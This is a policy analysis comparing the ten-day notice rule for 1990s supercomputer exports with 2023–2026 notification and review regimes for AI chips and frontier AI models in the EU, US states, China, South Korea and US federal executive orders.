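From 1996, an American company could sell a fairly powerful computer to a civilian customer in Russia or China without asking the government, and the company judged whether the customer was civilian. Some of these judgments were badly wrong. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) recounts that Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers for the site where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. A distributor in Hong Kong allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a weapons research institute run by the Chinese army.

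President Clinton signed the new controls on 18 November 1997 as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1998, despite two earlier veto threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). Section 1211 applied to computers faster than 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) bound for "Tier 3" countries, a group of 50 that included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. Computers above 7,000 MTOPS already needed a licence for those countries, so the notice requirement covered the range in between.

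### How the ten-day notice worked

The exporter notified the Commerce Department, which had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, State and Energy Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Any one of the five could object in writing within ten days. If none did, the law authorised the export, according to the text of section 1211 in Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. An objection meant that the exporter needed a licence to make the sale.

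Commerce put the law into practice through the Bureau of Export Administration's rule *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998). Under the rule, the exporter filled in the ordinary licence application form, which the bureau estimated would take 52.5 minutes. The ten days began only once the form was complete. On day 11 the exporter could phone a tracking service to confirm that nobody had objected, then ship the computer.

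The rule did not let officials pause the review period, so an official with a question about a customer had to object or let the sale go ahead. An objection turned the notice into a licence application, and Commerce could then ask for more information. This gave the agencies a simple way to handle doubtful cases under a short deadline without having to prove that the customer was dangerous.

An exporter who already knew that a customer was military could not use the notice and had to apply for a licence. The lack of an objection from the regulator within ten days did not protect an exporter who knew of a forbidden use.

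### What reviewers found in ten days

Before the law passed, the administration worried about the volume of notices. Sandy Berger, the national security adviser, warned of a "bureaucratic logjam", although a Commerce official had told Congress that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. Exporters filed 938 notices between 3 February 1998 and 19 March 1999, or about 16 a week. Not every notice led to a sale, so the two figures are not quite comparable, but the official estimate was far too low. A backlog could not hold up exports, because the law let each sale proceed after ten days unless somebody objected.

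The agencies objected to 101 of the 938 notices, or about 11%. The table's counts come from GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* (1999), and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Destination | Notices | Objections | Share of notices | Licence approved | Licence denied | Application returned without a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 503 | 59 | 12% | 9 | 3 | 47 |
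| Israel | 95 | 10 | 11% | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Russia | 94 | 3 | 3% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| India | 39 | 21 | 54% | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| All others | 207 | 8 | 4% | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 938 | 101 | 11% | 16 | 6 | 79 |

Most objections ended the sale without a formal refusal. Commerce returned 79 of the 101 applications, in some cases because the exporter had not supplied extra information within 30 days. In others, the customer had cancelled the order or the exporter had switched to a computer slower than 2,000 MTOPS, which needed no licence. Commerce had no system for tracking exporters who applied again, but a licensing officer told GAO that very few did. Many firms also withdrew from the EPA's chemical reviews once the agency raised a concern.

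The objections mostly came from agencies that already had reasons to distrust the customer. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected to 39 exports to China, 29 of which involved telecommunications customers that it believed had close ties to the Chinese military. Objections to exports to India were based mainly on sanctions that followed its nuclear tests in May 1998. Reviewers could compare the name on the form with what their agencies already knew, so they did not need to investigate these customers from scratch.

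Letting several agencies object also helped. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency raised 59 objections and the Defense Department 55, while Commerce raised only three. Commerce said an agency would often not object if another already had, so these figures understate how many sales each agency was concerned about. But a system that relied on Commerce alone might have stopped far fewer sales.

GAO considered the process a success because it had caught nine proposed exports to customers of concern who had earlier received computers without a licence. Commerce replied that these equalled only 2.61% of the earlier unlicensed exports. Neither figure shows how many dangerous customers the reviewers missed.

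The best check on that was to visit the computers after delivery, which the law also required. In the first year Commerce completed visits for 104 of 390 exports and found nothing wrong. It completed only one visit for the 191 computers that went to China, largely because China did not allow visits until June 1998 and the later agreement did not cover many of the sales. In another check, still unfinished when GAO reported, officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. A front company with no record would probably have passed a ten-day review, because the reviewers would not have recognized its name.

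The agencies used the ten days to check sales against known concerns, and that was enough time. An equally short window for AI training runs would probably let a regulator check whether a developer had a record of poor security or broken promises. It would not be long enough to investigate a danger nobody had seen before, which is the harder problem with a new frontier model.

### How ordinary computers overtook the threshold

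The speed threshold was out of date less than two years after the law passed. In October 1999, a single Motorola G4 processor ran at an estimated 2,469 MTOPS and an AMD Athlon at 2,130, according to GAO's *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999). By 2004, most new desktop computers ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. If the government had not raised the threshold, the supercomputer law would by then have covered ordinary office PCs.

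The President could raise the threshold, but first had to send Congress a report and wait. The report had to cover the availability of similar computers abroad, their possible military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. The wait was 180 days until Congress cut it to 60 in October 2000. The dates below come mainly from the chronology in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) and from the Department of Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2001).

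| Report to Congress | New notice threshold | When it took effect |
|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS | January 2000 |
| 16 February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS | 14 August 2000 |
| Late August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Late February 2001 |
| 19 January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 20 March 2001 |

The threshold rose more than fortyfold in about 14 months, and the government still struggled to keep up. It announced the rise to 12,500 MTOPS on 1 February 2000, just after the rise to 6,500 had taken effect. Commerce had promised to review the levels every six months, but for most of this period each change took effect only after another six months.

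The delay applied only to the notice threshold. The executive branch could raise the licence threshold immediately, and in October 2000 it stopped requiring licences for most Tier 3 exports up to 28,000 MTOPS. Exporters still had to give notice of anything above 12,500 MTOPS until Congress's review period ended the following February. On 20 March 2001 both thresholds reached 85,000 MTOPS. Any computer fast enough to need a notice now needed a licence instead, so exporters no longer had to file notices.

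But Congress did not repeal the law. The House rejected a repeal attempt in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207. As late as June 2017, the President delegated to the Commerce Secretary the job of reporting threshold changes to Congress.

The old threshold did not seriously harm the industry. Exporters spent an hour on paperwork for each notice and waited ten days, and GAO noted that only about 6% of US exports of these computers had gone to Tier 3 countries between January 1996 and September 1997. The demand on the government's time was a greater burden. By January 2002 Commerce had a backlog of about 700 site visits, some for computers that were no longer advanced enough to control.

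### Whether raising the threshold was safe

Raising the threshold exempted ordinary computers that still had military uses. In his July 1999 report, the President accepted that armed forces used computers of every speed and that no level was too slow for significant military work. A study for the Commerce and Defense Departments found that engineers used computers of 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS to design strike aircraft and develop sensors for finding submarines. Exports of computers in that range stopped requiring notice in January 2000.

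The administration raised the threshold because it thought these computers had become too common to control. Buyers in China and Russia could legally get individual processors of up to 1,900 MTOPS for civilian use and assemble faster machines themselves. They could also link several slower computers together, which a speed limit on single machines could not fully address. The Department of Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2002) said this ability had become widespread.

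GAO agreed that processors were getting faster and more widely available but doubted that the government had lost control of larger machines. Computers with eight Intel processors had only just gone on sale, and customers needed the manufacturer's help to add more. The administration had also not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", so GAO could not tell whether the new levels were appropriate.

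Congress had required the wait so that it could examine such decisions, but it did not get the analysis it wanted. The 1999 report discussed the economic importance of the computer industry but left out the effect on national security. The Defense and Commerce Departments replied that the armed forces depended on a strong American industry, which was true but did not address what the law required. Seven years later the government changed its measure of computer speed from MTOPS to weighted teraflops, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found that the President had not fully addressed the law's requirements.

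A law with a fixed compute threshold for AI training could have the same problem. If officials cannot change the number quickly, they will spend their time on models that have become ordinary. But if they can change it whenever many firms cross it, they may stop reviewing models that are still dangerous because there are too many to review. The computer controls suggest that a threshold needs a fast way to update it and a separate explanation of how the risk has changed. Congress asked for a delay and an explanation under those controls, but for the most part it got only the delay.

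### The 2023 notice for AI chips

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), Commerce's export control office, now called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created a similar procedure for chips. The Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) exception lets an exporter ship certain chips without an ordinary licence after giving 25 calendar days' notice. The exception covers shipments to China, Macau and other places under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered there, even if the chips are going to an office elsewhere.

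NAC covers chips that fall just below the main limits, which Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Launches Process for New Chip Export Notification Requirement* (2023) called "gray-zone" chips. It can also cover faster chips that their makers do not design or market for data centres. The exporter must submit the chip's processing performance, its performance density and a data sheet or other document showing how the maker designs and markets it. The notice also lists the parties to the sale and the shipment's volume and value.

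One notice, with a single 25-day review, can cover repeated shipments of the same product to the same customer, up to the quantity and value stated in the notice. Those amounts can be estimates of future sales, but the exporter normally needs a written purchase order before each shipment.

BIS can tell the exporter at any point in the 25 days that it needs a licence. If the exporter hears nothing by day 25, it checks the same tracking system that Commerce used for computers in 1998. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, the system then shows either a confirmation that the exporter can use NAC or an instruction to apply for a licence. The confirmation includes a number that the exporter enters in its export filing.

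NAC is nominally a notice procedure, but it comes close to affirmative clearance. The 1997 law expressly authorised an export after ten days without an objection, whereas the NAC regulation does not expressly allow an exporter to ship if the system fails to give an answer. The 25-day period pauses for a lapse in government funding, a catastrophe or a system failure lasting several days, but not for a question about the sale. If BIS still has doubts when the period ends, its remedy is to require a licence.

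Companies also cannot assume that BIS will clear an eligible chip. According to a summary of BIS guidance on JD Supra, the agency reviews each sale for national security concerns and may consider the type of product, the quantity, the customer and the intended use. BIS said it had no plans to publish a list of approved chips, because the same chip might be acceptable for one buyer but not for another. This test is broader than the 1998 speed threshold, but 25 days is little time to investigate an unfamiliar customer.

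The NAC regulation and BIS's filing instructions show a second way to design an export notice. They don't include the number of notices or refusals, so they provide no objection rate to compare with the 11% for computers.

The NAC exception appeared to remain in force in late 2026, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still had instructions for filing a NAC notice on its *License exceptions* page that August. In April 2024, BIS had moved exports to a less restricted group of countries into a separate exception that requires no notice. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that sales to the foreign offices of Chinese companies also need a licence. In *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg advised exporters to keep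 applying for licences for such sales unless an exception was available.

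## Existing notification duties for frontier AI and why they impose no wait

An exporter of certain AI chips must give the US government 25 days' notice, but a developer that already has the chips can start training a frontier model on them immediately. As of December 2026, the European Union, California and South Korea require developers of the largest models to report to the authorities, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. None of these laws makes developers wait for an answer. In practice, China does make developers wait, although its rules call the procedure a filing.

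### Who must report what, and when

The details for the American states come mainly from CSIS and from Kodama and Chen's *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), a guide for staff at AI companies.

| Law | Who reports to whom | What and when | Must the developer wait for a reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, to the European Commission | Notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of knowing that the model will reach it | No |
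| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories, to the Commission's AI Office | Safety framework within five business days of confirming it; model report by release, or up to 15 business days later | No |
| California SB 53 | Developers that have begun training a model of at least 10^26 FLOP, to the public and state officials | Transparency report by release; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; from large developers, regular summaries of internal-use risk | No |
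| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP with yearly revenue of at least $500 million, to the public and the state | Safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
| Illinois SB 315, approved by June 2026 | Frontier developers, to the public and the state | Safety framework; incident reports on California's timetable; evaluation by an outside party | No |
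| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of systems above 10^26 FLOP, to the science ministry | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | No |
| China's generative AI measures | Providers of public services, to the internet regulator | Security assessment and filing | Yes, in practice |

Some of these laws require a developer to finish certain work before release, such as assessing the model's risks or publishing a report. The developer controls how long that work takes, so it does not amount to a waiting period.

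### The EU notice

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models and poses "systemic risk", meaning it could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society across the EU. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's official text as of July 2026, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

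The notice is often due early. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* reproduces the Act's explanation that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing power in advance. A developer can therefore usually tell before training ends, and often before it starts, that the model will cross the threshold.

A developer that commits on 1 March to a training run far above 10^25 FLOP has until 15 March to notify the Commission, but it can start training on 2 March. Article 52 does not stop it from training or releasing the model while the Commission reads the notice. The notice also contains little information about danger, because the developer only has to show that the model meets the threshold.

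A developer can argue in its notice that the model is unusually harmless for its size, and Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline for deciding whether it agrees. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose argument succeeds is free of the extra safety duties once it is told of the decision, while one whose argument fails has owed them since the model crossed the threshold. A developer still waiting for a decision therefore has good reason to comply with those duties, but it can continue training in the meantime.

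These duties can apply even to a model kept in-house. The Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the EU market, for example when a process that relies on the model is essential to a service for other people or affects the rights of people in the EU.

This duty gives a government the earliest warning of any in the table. Lawmakers could add a waiting period to it, but they would have to move the deadline from two weeks after the developer knows to a date before training begins.

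### The model report can arrive after the model

The AI Act describes the safety duties for these models in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission by other means that it complies with the Act.

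The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires a model report. In it the developer describes the model, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and gives its evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

If a signatory releases a model on Tuesday 1 September, the AI Office should have the report by that day. But the signatory can send the full report as late as 22 September, three weeks after release, if the AI Office has already received an interim version and believes the signatory is acting in good faith. The interim version must justify the decision to proceed and describe any important changes in the wider risks.

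The closest the Code comes to a lead time is its deadline for the developer's safety framework, which describes the developer's general approach to risk. A company new to the Code must confirm its framework at least two weeks before release and no more than four weeks after its Article 52 notice. It then has five business days to share the framework with the AI Office. For a release on 1 September, the AI Office might first see the framework on 25 August. A week is very little time to review it, and the Code gives the AI Office no right to delay the release during its review.

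Signatories must also complete a full risk assessment before release. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with the model, as Kodama and Chen note, and usually calls for independent evaluators as well as the company's own. These steps could create a useful pause, but the developer decides whether the results are good enough. The Code also calls for developers to describe whether input from governments influences their decisions to proceed, which suggests that governments have no veto.

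### What the Commission can do after the notice

The Commission has the power to stop a model, but that power comes with no waiting period or objection window. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, access models and require developers to reduce risks, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, under the European Commission's *Article 93*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

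*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Article 52 does not automatically delay a release during an evaluation, so the Commission would have to choose to step in.

Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office's powers build up in stages. It first asks for documents, tests the model if the documents are not enough, and can then require changes. Before testing the model or requiring changes, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. This gives developers a fair chance to respond, but a popular model could reach many users in the meantime.

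The Commission sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

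A regulator that relies on later powers needs to hear about problems quickly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident of May 2026, and suggests this may be partly because the scope of the reporting duty is unclear. Advance notice has an advantage over incident reports because the developer must file it whether or not anything has gone wrong.

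### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The developer posts the report on its website and can release the model the same day, because no state official has to read the report first.

The law applies to any developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 FLOP. CSIS describes it as covering only companies with yearly revenue of at least $500 million, but in the statutory text that Kodama and Chen cite, revenue determines which developers are "large" and have extra duties. These duties include publishing and following a safety framework, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

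A large developer could therefore bind itself to a wait. If it promised in its framework to give outside testers 30 days with every new model, releasing one after 10 days would break the law. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it, so the wait would bind it only as long as it wanted.

SB 53 also covers unreleased models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they propose. If a developer starts using a model internally in early January, the state may not hear about the risks until the end of March.

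An early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition. The final text closely resembles SB 53, though it requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reports. Illinois kept mandatory outside evaluation in SB 315, which makes it the strictest of the three on this point. However, the evaluator is a private party, and CSIS lists no period during which the state could object to a release.

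The state laws also cover fewer models than EU law does. CSIS, citing the research group Epoch AI, counted three models above 10^26 FLOP in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates, and the real numbers may be higher because developers often keep their computing figures secret.

### The federal reports that ended in 2025

The United States briefly had a federal reporting duty as well. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The companies had to describe the training, their protection of the model weights, and the results of tests for dangerous behaviour.

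In September 2024 Commerce proposed turning this into a quarterly report. A company would have had to notify the department if it planned such a training run within the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer questions. The 30 days were only a deadline for the company's reply, and training could have continued throughout.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final rule. The review that his own executive order created in June 2026 is voluntary.

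### China's filing and South Korea's report

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Almost any public chatbot fits that description.

The Measures borrow their filing procedure from China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which give a provider ten working days to file *after* it starts offering the service. In practice, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has been stricter with generative AI. Providers submit safety assessments and test questions, officials try out the model, and the service opens to the public once the regulator has accepted the filing. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to everyone on 31 August 2023, after months of limited testing and with the regulator's approval.

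In practice this is affirmative clearance, because a provider that hears nothing cannot safely launch. The procedure is also hard to plan for because the practice differs from the written rule. A company that read only the 2022 deadline would expect to file after launch.

The Chinese procedure is still a poor model for controlling training runs. The Measures cover services for the public in mainland China and exempt research and internal use, so a company can train a frontier model and let its own staff use it before filing anything. Officials have also focused more on what a chatbot says, particularly about politics, than on whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

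South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A developer whose system exceeds the government's threshold of 10^26 FLOP must assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The Act sets no period before release in which the ministry can object. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation, but the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing fines.

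### Why developers do not have to wait

Official records explain why these laws are fairly light in general better than they explain the missing wait in particular.

The EU wanted to avoid delay. The European Commission said that in the first year the AI Office would work closely with signatories so that models could enter the EU market "without delay". The Code gives a similar reason for accepting late model reports. CSIS adds that member states' representatives were reluctant from the outset to put any obligations on frontier developers, and that EU legislators never seriously considered a power to order a model's shutdown. A mandatory pause before release therefore had little chance. It is reasonable to infer that the Commission's later powers made a pause seem less necessary, but neither source says that legislators accepted those powers in place of a pause.

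Under the 2023 US federal order, the Commerce Department relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets it survey companies about the country's industrial capacity. The department could use that power to ask about a training run but not to delay one. A mandatory wait would probably have needed a new law from Congress, and it is unknown whether the Biden administration would have used such a law.

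California's SB 1047 did not include a government review period, so its veto in September 2024 is limited evidence against one. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and it put duties on computing companies and auditors. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and could give the public a "false sense of security" when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That objection is to the bill's threshold, and it would also apply to a registration law with the same threshold.

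After the veto, Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) to guide the next attempt. It favoured transparency, and SB 53 followed much of its approach. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes the dilemma behind the law, which is that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early but leave people exposed to serious risks if they act too late. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that helps lawmakers decide what to do next.

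That is a good reason to begin with reports, but it does not rule out a wait. A regulator that saw each model before release would also gather evidence, and could act on it sooner. The Carnegie paper itself predicts that many governments will want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its deployment.

Industry opposition probably mattered as well. California's legislature added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it from the final text, much as New York did with RAISE. If neither state kept a duty to hire a private evaluator, a government review with power to delay a release would presumably have been harder to pass. Such opposition failed in Illinois, however.

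Another plausible reason, also an inference, is the lack of a capable reviewer. In a July 2025 statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face the strictest duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. In May 2026 Christoph still considered the AI Office badly short of resources and qualified independent evaluators even scarcer. The experts and Christoph were discussing enforcement of the existing law, and a waiting period would add deadlines to that work.

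The surge in US merger filings in 2021 showed that a staff shortage is a much stronger argument against affirmative clearance than against a short wait with passive clearance. An overworked AI regulator could spend its 30 days on the two or three models that worried it most, and the others would go ahead much as they do now, but a month later.

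## The voluntary 30-day review in the United States since June 2026

The United States has offered frontier developers a voluntary 30-day government review since June 2026. President Trump created the review on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. Ten days later, without any review period, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models that were already released.

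### What the order provides

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or defend against cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

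The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model
- give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure

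The executive order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to partners. Much of the press described them as coming before public release, including The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) and Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The two descriptions mean the same thing only if the developer skips the partner stage. Suppose a developer gives officials access on 1 March, shares the model with banks and power companies on 31 March, and opens it to everyone on 1 June. The government then has access 30 days before any partner and three months before the public.

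The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer three days or none. The order sets no penalty for refusing and gives officials no procedure for stopping a release if they find a dangerous capability during the review. Under subsection 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing new AI models or making them available.

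That clause limits only what officials can base on section 3. Section 5 of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and it gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court.

The classified test covers only cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would apparently fall outside it. Wilson Sonsini points out that a developer has little chance of challenging the NSA's decision, because the record is classified and the order contains no standard for the decision.

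### How 90 days became 30

Trump had planned to sign a very similar order on 21 May. The draft, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed in full, allowed up to 90 days of government access and already contained the clause against mandatory licensing. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes in the signed version, the shorter window and the addition of the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult. Gold and Holmes's *White House postpones executive order on AI* reports that some companies had wanted about 14 days.

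Officials wanted the time to find and fix weaknesses in software. A model that is good at hacking can find flaws in systems that hospitals and banks already use, and defenders want to fix those flaws before attackers get the same model.

Opponents saw the period mainly as a delay. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and a current adviser, reportedly told Trump that companies were already cooperating and that a review could slow them down and help China. He also warned that a voluntary review could later become mandatory. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI spoke to Trump in the hours before he called off the signing, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). An industry source raised with Axios the question of whether a company that gave the US government 90 days with a model could still share it with allied governments that wanted to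 run their own safety tests.

Other companies were more willing. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the voluntary review in the May draft. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that executives at several of the largest firms told the White House it could not delay an order forever, because their models were becoming more powerful. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the plan with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Trump approved it on 1 June after deciding that a 30-day review had enough industry support.

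WIRED calls the signing a victory for Wiles over Sacks. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with getting the shorter window and keeping the review voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Both accounts may be right, since Wiles got her order and it included much of what Sacks wanted.

Neither account includes an estimate of how long the tests would take, and the agencies had not yet designed them. The 30-day period looks like a political compromise, so it is weak evidence of how much time a reviewer needs.

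### The export directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a notice that a particular firm needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before it exported or transferred its Fable and Mythos models to any foreign person, including foreigners inside the United States and its own foreign employees.

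Americans could still legally use the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The company said the government had given no specific details of its national security concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026).

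Commerce later allowed Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert, 18 days after issuing it.

Exporters of fast computers in 1998 had a better procedure, because they knew which machines required notice and could ship on day 11 if no agency had objected. Anthropic learned only after launching the product that it needed a licence, and Commerce had no deadline for telling it so. The directive shows that the US government can effectively shut down a released model within days without a notify-and-wait law.

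Export law is a clumsy substitute for such a law, however. The directive controlled who could access the models, and would not have stopped Anthropic's American staff from using them or training a successor. A developer that could verify its users' nationalities might also have kept selling to Americans, however dangerous the models were. EIN Presswire quotes Anthropic as accepting that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Several bills introduced in 2026 would create a mandatory review.

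### The secret framework of August 2026

On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by its deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented it to selected companies the next day. They had earlier shared a draft and received the companies' edits, but did not let anyone scan or photograph the final text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, said the companies were essentially relying on memory. The text was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

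The fullest account of the contents is an earlier article from 4 August, also titled Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is based on people whom officials had briefed:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download.
- During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
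- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to public release, rather than early versions.

Axios does not specify whether the access limits apply to the developer's employees or the government's. If they apply to the developer's, a company that joins would have to restrict internal deployment for up to a month, which no US law requires.

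A nearly finished model is easier to test, because reviewers see roughly what customers will get, but a review at that stage comes too late to affect training or early internal use.

Excluding open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, since a developer cannot undo their release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering whether to include open models.

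It is not clear which companies have committed to the review. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among those taking part. But Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House announced no agreements after the briefing, and a company can attend a briefing without promising to submit a model. People in the industry told Semafor that firms that were not at the briefing may stay out because they know too little about the framework.

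There also appears to be no public list of the models reviewed or how long each review took. The FTC publishes such figures for mergers every year, and GAO counted objections to computer exports within about a year of that rule taking effect. Without similar figures for AI, outsiders cannot tell whether officials use the full 30 days or have ever persuaded a developer to change a model or delay a release.

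### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that each company commits to controlling the risks of its models during training and deployment, and to having an internal team check those controls. An outside auditor tests whether the controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees the results.

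The accord covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, so its scope is wider than that of the June order's classified test. But it sets no waiting period or penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Trump called it "morally binding". The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could take action against a company that breaks its public promises. The paper also criticizes the accord for leaving companies unsure when, and on what grounds, the government may intervene. The accord leaves the 30-day review voluntary and does not specify what officials should do with a worrying result.

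On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, as Gizmodo reported that month in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*. The NSA, an intelligence agency, already decides which models the June order covers, and the appointment gave the intelligence services a larger role in AI policy.

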